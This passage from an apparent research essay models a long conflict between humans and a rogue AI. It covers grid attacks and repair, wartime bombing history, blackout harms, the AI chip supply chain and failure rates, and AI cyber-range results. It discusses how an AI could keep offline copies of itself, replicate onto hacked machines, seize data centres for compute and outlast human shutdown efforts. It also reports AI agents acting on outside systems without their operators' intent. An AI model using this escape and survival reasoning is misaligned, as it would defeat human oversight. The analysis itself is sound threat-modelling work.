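| Two years | 99 percent | 98 percent | 50 percent |

With a stored spare, the site still runs two-thirds of the time if an attack disables it a month after every repair. Without one, a hit every four years would halve its output. In the growth models, an attacker had to destroy a certain share of the machines each year to stop them from multiplying. Here, a few hits can do a great deal of harm if replacement is slow enough.

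Ukraine's experience supports this emphasis on spares. DiXi Group found that standardised parts and mobile substations sped up recovery more than larger amounts of aid money did, and could shorten it from weeks to days. Much of Ukraine's equipment is Soviet-era, and compatible replacements are hard to find. A machine civilisation could design its grid around a few interchangeable parts from the start, which would give it a considerable advantage over a country that inherited a mix of equipment.

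Repairs also depend on having enough workers. The IEA recommends that companies keep engineers on their own staff, because outside contractors may not be available when an attack happens. UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid* cites an estimate that the sites most important to the country have a staff shortage of 25 to 30 percent. Repair crews have to leave when the air-raid alarm sounds, and some have been attacked while working. UNN's *Russia continues attacking energy infrastructure; parts of eight regions are without electricity* (2026) reports that a Russian drone injured a worker during a repair in Sloviansk.

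In Ukraine, Iberia and the Gulf, people owned and repaired the damaged equipment. An AI without its own repair workers could not have done what DTEK did in November 2026. There is no sign that today's robots could do this work, since even the ground robots at the front depend on human mechanics. Robots that could do it would have a clear advantage over human crews, because they could keep working through an air-raid alarm and their owner might accept losing some of them.

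### Many small generators

Ukraine has also reduced the damage by spreading its generators out. The IEA reports that attacks have damaged or destroyed more than half the capacity of Ukraine's large, centralised power plants but only 7 percent of its distributed generation, which includes rooftop solar panels and small gas engines. Small generators are harder to find and quicker to replace, and damage to one doesn't stop the others.

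I think the 7 percent figure overstates how safe small generators would be if the whole country relied on them. Russia had good reason to attack the big plants first. Without big plants to attack, it would have aimed more weapons at the small generators, though each hit would have achieved much less.

Small local power sources have not been enough to replace Ukraine's big plants. *The Staying Power of Ukrainian Lights* (Jermalavičius, Rõigas and colleagues, 2025) concludes that small local grids can make a country much more resilient but can't fully replace the large grid. Olena Pavlenko, director of DiXi Group, likewise told the news agency AFP that distributed generation would not cover Kyiv's needs.

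The difficulty would be greater for a large data centre. Solar panels produce about a fifth of their rated power on average, so a centre using 100 megawatts day and night would need around 500 megawatts of panels, covering some 5 square kilometres. It would also need at least 1,400 megawatt-hours of batteries to get through a 14-hour night. DTEK's new battery system, among the largest in Europe, stores 400 megawatt-hours across six sites. This is feasible with enough money, and DTEK took only six months to build its batteries once planning was complete. An attacker would have trouble destroying every panel, but the owner could not hide them.

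Diesel generators are easier to install but harder to keep supplied. The same data centre would burn about 650,000 litres of diesel a day, or nearly 20 road tankers' worth. Storing enough for three days is practical, but a year's supply would be more than 230 million litres.

### German factories and German oil

In the Second World War, both sides had several years to adapt. German arms production more than tripled between early 1942 and July 1944, while the bombing of Germany became much heavier, according to the September 1945 summary report of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey. The American government had set up the survey in late 1944, and its staff of more than 1,000 inspected German factories and questioned German officials.

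In February 1944, American bombers damaged or destroyed three-quarters of the buildings at plants that made 90 percent of Germany's aircraft. Yet Germany produced almost twice as many single-engine fighters a month in the first half of that year as in the second half of 1943. Machine tools often survived when the walls and roof around them were destroyed, and managers moved them to smaller workshops. German industry also had spare capacity because many factories had worked only one shift a day.

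The Allies badly damaged the factories that made ball bearings, which nearly all machinery needs, but the survey found no measurable effect on essential war production. German firms had bearings in stock, redesigned equipment to use fewer of them, and dispersed the factories. Calculations like the earlier one, in which attackers stopped a whole industry by closing a few special plants, can easily underestimate how well engineers manage with less.

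During the Second World War, Germany made much of its fuel from coal in a limited number of very large plants. The Allies began to attack these plants systematically in May 1944, and their production of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 tons in September. Germany put as many as 350,000 people to work repairing, rebuilding and dispersing its oil industry. At Leuna, one of the largest plants, workers repeatedly restarted production, but the bombers came back 22 times in less than a year, and output averaged 9 percent of capacity. Germany still had new aircraft, but it no longer had enough fuel to fly them or to train their pilots properly.

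A chemical plant of that size was much harder to move into small workshops than machine tools were. Fuel stocks were small, and aircraft could not fly on anything else. The Allies also attacked again before repairs were complete, whereas they had left the ball-bearing factories alone for months after the big raids of 1943, which gave the Germans time to reorganise.

Historians have disputed the survey ever since. Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that, from the spring of 1943, the bombing of the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel district, stopped arms production from growing for most of a year. If so, the survey's comparison between 1942 and 1944 does not show one of the main successes of the bombing. Richard Overy stresses that production would have risen further without the attacks, and that Germany had to use a large share of its guns and ammunition for air defence.

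Others doubt that oil deserves so much credit. The survey itself called the attack on transport the decisive blow to the German economy. Alfred Mierzejewski develops that argument in *The Collapse of the German War Economy* (1988), tracing how damage to railways and canals cut factories off from coal. The dispersal of production had made the disruption worse, because parts now had to travel between many small workshops. Gian Gentile argues in *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?* (2001) that the air force shaped the survey's questions and therefore some of its answers. The survey's staff also had to rely on German production statistics, which Albert Speer's armaments ministry had reasons to make look good.

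These disagreements are mostly about how much each kind of attack contributed. Aircraft production still recovered, and fuel supplies still collapsed. A machine civilisation would probably adapt at least as well as German industry did if it had spare factories, stocks and time. Its prospects would be worse if it relied on something it could neither store nor replace, and its enemies could keep attacking the plants that made it.

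### Who suffers more when the power stays off

An AI in a data centre would stop as soon as the generators failed, whereas people can live without electricity for a long time. But the AI's files can survive on suitable storage for years, and if the computers stay dry and intact, it can start again when the power returns. The harm a long blackout does to people builds up, and much of it is permanent.

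Water is often the first serious problem. *One of largest Russian attacks yet on Ukraine’s energy system* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that an attack in early November 2026 cut off Kyiv's water and much of its electricity. Tall buildings need pumps to get water to the upper floors. *A 20-kilogram scooter on the 12th floor* (Harasym, 2026) analyses answers from 170 Kyiv residents, some of whom describe cuts of 12 hours or more and flats that have electricity but no water or working lift. Readers of one website chose whether to answer, so the survey can't show how common these problems were, but it does show that restoring electricity doesn't immediately restore everything else.

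Cold can make the damage permanent. In January 2026, more than 5,500 residential buildings in Kyiv had no heating. According to DiXi Group, the city's other services came back with the electricity that winter if the shortage was mild enough, but past a certain threshold, pipes, generators and old equipment broke faster than crews could repair them.

Hospitals have generators, but these need fuel. Ukraine's energy support fund has paid for solar panels at 83 hospitals. In Zhytomyr, a hospital with solar panels and a small set of batteries can keep intensive care and surgery going for several hours. This helps in a rolling blackout but not in one that lasts for weeks. In *What Happens During a Blackout* (2011), the German parliament's office for technology assessment expected health care to be seriously impaired within 24 hours of a large blackout and to have largely collapsed by the end of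 the first week.

Food lasts a little longer. According to official US advice, it stays safe for four hours in an unopened refrigerator and about two days in a full freezer. After that, a city depends on dry and tinned food, and on deliveries, which rely on warehouses and fuel stations that also need electricity.

Puerto Rico provides the best evidence on a very long blackout in a modern society. Hurricane Maria cut off power to 1.6 million customers in September 2017, and restoring it to all of them took nearly a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than normal died in the following months, or about one inhabitant in 1,100. The official count at the time was 64. The blackout did not cause all of these deaths, since the storm also destroyed homes and blocked roads. The island received food, fuel and repair crews from the mainland, so a country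 that had to manage alone would probably fare worse.

Long blackouts have not usually made people give in. Ukraine has kept fighting through four winters of attacks on its energy system. The Strategic Bombing Survey found that air raids badly lowered morale in Germany but that most people kept working. An AI could not count on making people obey by cutting off their electricity, though the attempt might kill a great many of them.

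Whether a grid failure would harm humans or an AI more also depends on how the AI gets its power and repairs. An AI that relies on human workers would harm itself by leaving them without water, heating and food. A machine civilisation with its own power plants and repair robots could let the public grid fail with little harm to itself, so people who shut down the grid to stop it would hurt themselves more than the machines.

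Cutting power only to the data centres would be better than cutting it to everyone. Ukraine's grid operators already decide which districts get power and when, and industry faces limits on how much it uses. They can do this because they control the grid and most users have no other supply. Operators could not cut off an AI that generated its own electricity or had taken over their control systems.

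Outside help has been important in all the recoveries since 2022. Ukraine imports electricity and equipment from the rest of Europe, Spain restarted its grid partly with power from its neighbours, and Amazon's customers moved to regions that the war had not affected. Much less help would be available in a continent-wide blackout, which could be caused by a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion far above the ground. People in large cities could then run out of water and food long before new transformers arrived, while any machines that still had working solar panels could keep running.

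## How far AI hardware depends on its supply chain

Amazon could order new computers to replace the ones it lost in the Gulf. An AI in a long conflict could do the same only while somebody was still making AI chips, and a handful of companies make nearly all of them. But the world already has millions of these chips, and they would keep working for some time if production stopped.

### From quartz to a working server

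An AI chip starts as quartz. Manufacturers extract silicon from it, purify the silicon, melt it in bowls made of exceptionally pure quartz, pull out a single large crystal and slice that into wafers. Ordinary quartz is plentiful, but mines in one part of North Carolina supply most of the quartz pure enough for the bowls, with their share usually estimated at 70 to 90 percent. Two Japanese companies make about half of the world's wafers.

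A chip factory then prints circuits on the wafers with lithography machines. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines (IBTimes Australia, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026). ASML sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). ASML in turn depends on 5,100 suppliers (ASML, *2025 Annual Report*).

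Most of the factories that use these machines for AI processors belong to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC had 72.5 percent of the world market for contract chipmaking, according to TrendForce figures reported by Focus Taiwan. Its share of the most advanced chips is higher, usually put at around 90 percent. Chipmakers name each generation of their technology in nanometres, with lower numbers for newer generations. TSMC earned 66 percent of its wafer revenue from the 5-nanometre generation and newer ones (TSMC, 2026).

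TSMC has rivals at this level. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre chips on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did. But they would need far more capacity to replace TSMC.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of 12 to 16 stacked layers of memory chips. *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring* (Sharma, 2026) lists Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States as the three companies that dominate the memory market. A packaging plant mounts the processor and the memory side by side and joins them with very fine connections. TSMC does much of this packaging too, which Tom's Hardware gives as one reason TSMC grew so much faster than its competitors in 2025.

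Finally, other companies build the packaged chips into servers and install them with power, cooling and network cables. Many firms in many countries can do this, so it would be the easiest step to replace.

### Why a new chip factory takes years

TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024, later than planned. It blamed part of the delay on a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, and sent experienced people from Taiwan. Memory plants are no quicker to build. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026) reports that a new $13 billion SK Hynix plant should start operating only in 2030.

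A finished factory building still needs machines, and buyers have to wait for them. ASML doesn't expect to meet all the demand for its equipment in 2027 or 2028, and some customers are already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030. The factory also needs staff with the tacit knowledge described earlier. Engineers learn slowly, partly because a wafer takes about three months to pass through a factory, so they may wait weeks to find out whether an adjustment worked.

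A company that already has the staff it needs and equipment on order can expand much faster than a newcomer. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion, targets record five-fab ramp in 2026* (2026) reports that TSMC planned to start ramping up production at five 2-nanometre factories in a single year.

Even so, the slowest supplier limits the pace. ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30 percent for 2028 and is looking for ways to add more. If its output grew by 30 percent every year, it would double in about 2.6 years, compared with one year for Binder's whole automated economy. The 30 percent isn't a physical limit, because ASML has to worry about building too much and a machine civilisation at war would not.

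Computing power has grown much faster than that. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world's total AI computing power tripled in 2025. New chips do more work than old ones, and manufacturers have moved production from other goods to AI. Eventually they will have little production left to move.

### Interruptions that did little harm

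Hurricane Helene closed North Carolina's quartz mines at the end of September 2024 but did not cause the worldwide chip shortage that many commentators warned of. The mining companies' plants suffered little damage and restarted within weeks, while customers used their existing stocks. If the closure had lasted a year, manufacturers would have had to rely on synthetic quartz and on deposits elsewhere, at a higher price.

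Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 caused a similar scare. Ukrainian companies purified about half of the neon that chipmakers use in their lasers, and the main producers stopped work within weeks. The price rose several times over. But chipmakers had stocks, learned to recycle the gas and bought more from China and South Korea, and their factories kept running.

The earthquake that struck Taiwan on 3 April 2024 was the island's strongest in 25 years. TSMC had more than 70 percent of its equipment working again within ten hours and all of it within three days. It lost about NT$3 billion (roughly $90 million), well under 1 percent of that quarter's revenue. None of its EUV machines were damaged and the power stayed on. The earthquake is good evidence that the factories can withstand shaking, but we can't infer much from it about how quickly TSMC could replace one.

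### Shortages that lasted

The chip shortage of 2021 began with a change in demand. Carmakers cancelled orders when the pandemic started, and chip factories sold the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics. When demand for cars recovered, the factories had no capacity to spare. A winter storm in Texas and a fire in a Japanese factory then worsened the shortage. The Japanese factory took about a month to restart and about three months to recover fully.

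A US government survey found that the typical chip user's stock fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021. Carmakers built millions fewer vehicles than planned, often because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars. Some chips for cars remained scarce into 2023.

The memory shortage of 2026 began because AI companies wanted far more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not because of an accident. Each bit of HBM uses factory capacity that could have made about three bits of ordinary memory. Dell and HP were already warning of a shortage in November 2025, and Lenovo had begun to stockpile memory, according to The Straits Times' *Tech firms from Dell to HP warn of memory chip squeeze* (2025).

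TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026) reports that revenue from the main type of computer memory rose 369 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the amount shipped grew by only about 4 percent. It also reports that the price of one common memory chip rose from $8.70 to $48 in 11 months. Shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20 percent. Some traders think prices will soon level off, but SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030.

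In these cases, stocks and substitutes covered stoppages of a few days or weeks, while the shortages that lasted for years occurred because demand outgrew factory capacity. Nothing so far has halted a large part of the world's advanced chip production for months. The industry might cope worse now than in 2024 because it has less in reserve. TechRadar's *The memory chip market is heading toward a severe shortage* (2026) reports an analyst's claim that Samsung and SK Hynix hold less than ten days' worth of memory.

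### How often AI chips fail

If chip production stopped entirely, AI systems would have to run on the chips already installed. The companies and laboratories that run large clusters publish failure counts, but most of these are counts of interruptions, after which the chip often works again.

Titan, a supercomputer at a US government laboratory, ran 18,688 GPUs from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, gives their average time to failure as about 2.8 years and bases its loss rate of 0.3 a year on that figure. Many of the early chips failed sooner than expected, and the replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer, so Titan's failure rate may have been unusually high.

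Meta had better results in 2024 when it trained its language model Llama 3. It counted 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI calculates that this is about one failure per chip every nine years. It stresses that the failures at Meta and on Titan did not necessarily destroy the chips, and it assumes an average chip lifetime of five years in its own estimates.

Meta's engineers have since published newer figures. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. That is 0.84 interruptions per server a year. Faults in the GPUs themselves, including their memory, caused about 32 percent of them. With eight GPUs to a server, the usual number, each GPU would have had such a fault at a rate of

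0.84 × 0.32 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.03 a year.

So even if each of these faults had destroyed a GPU, Meta would have lost only about 3 percent of its GPUs a year. The rate is low partly because Meta quickly removes GPUs that malfunction, and an owner with no replacements would be slower to remove them.

Other operators report far more failures. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM for hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures requiring repair by the manufacturer. Good maintenance can greatly reduce the failure rate. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that engineers cut the daily failure rate of a cluster with thousands of GPUs from 2 percent to 0.1 percent by dealing with recurring faults.

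It isn't clear whether newer chips will last as long. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that memory errors occur about 3.2 times as often on the H100 as on its predecessor, the A100. Memory was also the most common cause of interruptions in the job that Salpekar and colleagues describe.

Companies often replace AI chips long before they break, because new ones do more work for the same electricity. The big cloud companies write off their servers over six years, and analysts quoted by SiliconANGLE expect that period to fall to five. An owner who couldn't buy newer chips would keep using the old ones beyond these accounting periods.

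### Running down the stock

Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of these H100 equivalents were already running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Most of this hardware was less than two years old. The estimates don't subtract retired chips, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* argues that this makes little difference while the total is growing so fast.

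If a constant share *f* of the chips fails each year and nobody makes new ones, the time until half are left is

ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − *f*) years.

The table applies this to 16 million H100-equivalents. It treats every failure as permanent, which is too pessimistic for most of the rates.

| Yearly loss | Basis | Half left after | Left after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | GPU faults in Meta's recent training job | 23 years | 11.8 million |
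| 10 percent | Llama 3 | 6.6 years | 5.6 million |
| 15 percent | Assumed middle case: an average lifetime of six to seven years | 4.3 years | 3.1 million |
| 30 percent | Titan | 1.9 years | 450,000 |
| 46 percent | IBM's highest rate, 5 percent a month | 1.1 years | 34,000 |

How much computing power an AI would need is uncertain. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 to do all its research and serve its roughly one billion users. If the world's stock of AI chips shrank by 15 percent a year, it would take almost 14 years to fall to that size, or about six years at Titan's rate.

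However, a rogue AI would be very unlikely to control the whole stock. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71 percent of it, by Epoch AI's count, and they would presumably try to keep it. An AI that held 1 percent would start with 160,000 H100-equivalents and have about 31,000 left after ten years at the 15 percent rate.

The assumption of a constant failure rate also becomes doubtful over such long periods, because a ten-year-old chip may be much more likely to fail in the next year than a new one. Epoch AI models this by assuming that lifetimes cluster around five years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. If all 16 million chips were new at the start, only about 7,000 would still work after ten years. With the same average lifetime but a constant failure rate, more than 2 million would still work. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, because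 nobody has run large numbers of modern AI chips for ten years.

### Repair, spares and lighter use

Many failures are not caused by the chip. In the training job at Meta, storage drives, network cables, software bugs and scheduled maintenance all caused interruptions, and a restart often fixed the problem. An owner could also combine the working parts of two broken servers. If repairs saved half of the chips that would otherwise be lost, a 20 percent yearly loss would fall to 10 percent, and it would take more than six and a half years, rather than three, to lose half the chips.

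The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* states that machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after a repair, so they were kept out of large training runs. *AIReSim* (2026) likewise notes that a small proportion of servers cause most of the recurring failures. If an owner removed these servers, the remaining machines might be more reliable than the average figures suggest, at least until they wore out.

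Keeping most of the chips switched off would help more. An AI that held all 16 million H100-equivalents could run 4 million at a time and store the rest. If the running chips failed at 15 percent a year, it would need 600,000 replacements a year, and the store would last 20 years. It would have more than twice OpenAI's computing power throughout. This assumes that the stored chips don't deteriorate, which would require keeping them in clean, dry buildings. Judging by the figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the AI would still need about 5 gigawatts of electricity. It would also need robots or people to swap the chips.

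Most published failure rates come from training, which works the hardware very hard, so they don't show how much lighter loads and lower temperatures would reduce failures.

Hardware failures disrupt training most, because the usual method runs thousands of GPUs in lockstep and a fault in one stops them all. Salpekar and colleagues found that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take ten minutes to restart, so it would do useful work only 44 percent of the time. Their new method raises this to 80 percent by letting the unaffected groups of GPUs carry on. Spare machines also help. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui (2025) calculates that large systems need 5 to 20 percent more hardware than the job itself requires. An AI with an ageing stock of GPUs could therefore keep running copies of itself for years after training a better successor had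 become difficult.

### Slow starvation

The concentration of the chip industry gives humans an advantage in a long conflict. If humans controlled even one essential step, such as the production of EUV machines or HBM, a machine civilisation could not keep increasing its computing power once its stocks ran out. Existing factories could keep making chips without new EUV machines until their current ones wore out, but a loss of HBM would stop production of today's AI chips almost at once, although engineers could design slower processors that use ordinary memory.

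None of this would stop an AI that was already running, so humans who had to win within weeks or months would have to cut off its power or seize its computers. The AI could also keep using its existing chips while it learned to make more, though learning could take decades if Lee's guess about how long people would need to restart the industry also holds for machines. If the present stock shrank by 15 percent a year, about 620,000 H100-equivalents would be left after 20 years, roughly what Elon Musk's AI company used at the end of 2025. But if the chips wore out at the rate assumed in Epoch AI's model, practically none would be left by then.

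People need chips too, since phones, cars and medical equipment use the same kinds of memory as data centres. When memory ran short in 2026, buyers of phones and PCs went without. For most other purposes, people can manage with older and simpler chips, which many more countries produce. Losing only the most advanced factories would therefore hurt AI more than everyday life. But it would also hurt any AI systems on the human side, whose chips would wear out just as fast as the enemy's.

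## Cyberattacks by and against AI systems

An AI short of chips could hack into somebody else's data centre and use the chips there. It could also try to shut down its opponents' power plants and factories through the software that controls them, and they could do the same to its own. Most evidence of the physical harm such attacks cause comes from states attacking other states.

### Attacks with physical effects

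Stuxnet, the worm that Roko contrasts with Skynet, broke centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010) that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. But Kim Zetter's *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014) reports that the plant normally replaced about a tenth of its centrifuges every year, so the worm did about as much damage as a year of ordinary wear. Estimates of how long it delayed the nuclear programme range from almost no time to about two years.

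On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and switching it on by hand. Repairing the control systems took much longer, and the companies had to run parts of the network manually for months. In December 2016, another attack cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for roughly an hour. The industrial security company Dragos concluded in 2019 that the 2016 attackers had also tried to damage equipment but failed. Such damage could have made the blackout far longer.

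Such attacks are rare partly because they need a lot of preparation. The hackers of 2015 had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months, and the makers of Stuxnet needed detailed knowledge of one particular plant. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer argues that hackers must trade off speed, destructiveness and control, so faster or more destructive operations are more likely to go wrong. The effects are mostly short-lived because the equipment usually survives and people can restart it.

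States may also have held back from cyberattacks to avoid starting a war. But Russia has had a strong motive to black out Ukraine since 2022, and it has done so mainly with missiles and drones. Its hackers contributed to an outage in October 2022, according to the security company Mandiant, but the effect was minor compared with the missile damage.

AI could make preparing a cyberattack much quicker, but it would not make hacking any better at destroying transformers. Automation might make recovery harder, because a power station without staff has nobody to operate a switch by hand. A machine civilisation would have the same problem unless its robots could do the manual work.

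### How capable AI systems are

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government organisation that tests advanced AI models, often before their release. Some of its tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. A model completes a range if it reaches the final goal without human help.

| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 |
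| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones represents a small, weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the first version of that Anthropic model completed 22 of the steps on average, and the next best model averaged 16.

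Cooling Tower is closer to the attacks on Ukraine's grid. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview failed the attack because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version succeeded within weeks.

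Zero Energy is much harder. It represents a company with stronger security and sensitive research, and its builders did not plant a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* is the source for the run counts and reports that an unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

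The 12 successes show that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve this network reliably, but because they all came from one network, they are weaker evidence about how many others it could break into.

AISI also estimates how quickly these skills are improving. It records how long smaller hacking tasks take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. That rate implies almost a sixfold increase in a year, compared with less than threefold at the earlier rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

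It is unclear how far they exceeded them, because the tests had become too easy. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also estimated how long many of the tasks take humans instead of measuring it. But leaving out any one model would have changed the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5 months, so a single lucky result doesn't explain the trend.

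On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety rules, which no model had reached before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is sufficient:

- The model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

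In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI decided that its safeguards were strong enough to release the model, but initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI may want to advertise how powerful its model is, but its account is more credible because the limit delayed a product and AISI's later result supports it. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the disallowed requests in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such refusals help against human criminals, but they wouldn't stop an AI acting on its own.

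Some evidence also comes from outside Britain and OpenAI. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that leading AI systems could already complete a "non-trivial fraction" of realistic attack tasks. The systems also found flaws that were not part of the test.

### What the simulated networks leave out

Real companies often have people watching for intruders. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no human or AI team that could respond to an attack. In The Last Ones, a model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

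This could make a large difference. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and at each step defenders have a 5 percent chance of noticing the intruder and throwing it out. Then

chance of finishing = 0.95³² ≈ 19 percent.

If the defenders had a 10 percent chance of stopping the attack at each step, only 3 percent of attacks would succeed, compared with 72 percent if the chance were 1 percent. The simulated networks show how an attacker performs when this chance is almost zero, so RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to such tests.

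A configuration error also made Zero Energy easier by giving the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limitations. One of the usual Windows protections was switched off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no real users, old equipment or cloud services. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. This last limitation matters less when assessing the threat from a rogue AI, which might have removed its safeguards or never had any.

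Yet the models might do better than these results suggest. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and larger budgets or better supporting software could improve them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity authority, also considers many real networks less secure than Zero Energy. The NCSC thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, but says the test doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

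An AI looking for money or computers could choose the weakest networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so $1 million would pay for about 6,000 similar attempts, and the attacker would profit even if most of them failed. But an attacker targeting a particular power company can't move on to an easier one.

*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AI agents also acted on outside systems several times in 2026 without their operators intending it, including during one of AISI's own tests. People have used AI in attacks on governments too. The Jakarta Post mentions separate cases involving the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry. Engadget reports that some of the ministry's online services were down for days. This disruption was serious but of a familiar kind, and it destroyed no equipment.

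### Copying software and reproducing hardware

An AI that breaks into more computers can copy itself onto them, which can make it much harder to switch off. If its files take up a terabyte, a connection of 10 gigabits a second could send them to another data centre in about 13 minutes, whereas Binder's automated economy needs about a year to double its stock of machines.

But the copy also needs a suitable computer to run on. If each running copy needs 16 GPUs, an AI with access to 160,000 GPUs can run 10,000 copies, however many sets of its files it has stored. It could hide its files on a million hacked office computers, but almost none of them could run it at a useful speed. Taking over a data centre also doesn't add to the world's supply of chips, which fail just as fast however many copies of its files the AI has.

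Whether an AI could replicate itself across the internet also remains uncertain. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success rates in AISI's tests of the skills needed rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. AISI thought at the time that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to obtain and keep computing power. It had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate spontaneously.

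AISI tests these skills separately, in simulated settings, so a high score doesn't prove that a model could carry out the whole process, though a model that can't do the separate tasks probably can't replicate itself. The latest results in AISI's report come from the third quarter of 2025, before Mythos Preview and Astra, so they probably understate what the best models can do now. Better evidence about early 2026 comes from METR, which found more recently that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but not make them very robust.

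An AI could still use hacking to obtain hardware indirectly. It could steal money and buy servers through human allies, or take control of a highly automated factory. But the factory would be useful only while people kept supplying it and didn't turn it off. As companies automate more of the supply chain, an AI could gain more by taking over their software.

### Disabling an AI by cyber means

People defending themselves against a rogue AI could lock it out of accounts, delete its files, or interfere with its robots and power supply. Past attacks on human organisations suggest that interrupting the AI this way would be easier than destroying it.

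In June 2017, the malicious program NotPetya disabled most of the computers at the Danish shipping company Maersk, which reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Andy Greenberg's *Sandworm* (2019) explains that the recovery depended on one surviving copy of essential data, in an office in Ghana that had been offline because of a power cut. An AI could deliberately keep offline copies of itself and use them to restore itself, as long as its hardware was intact and it had people or robots to do the work.

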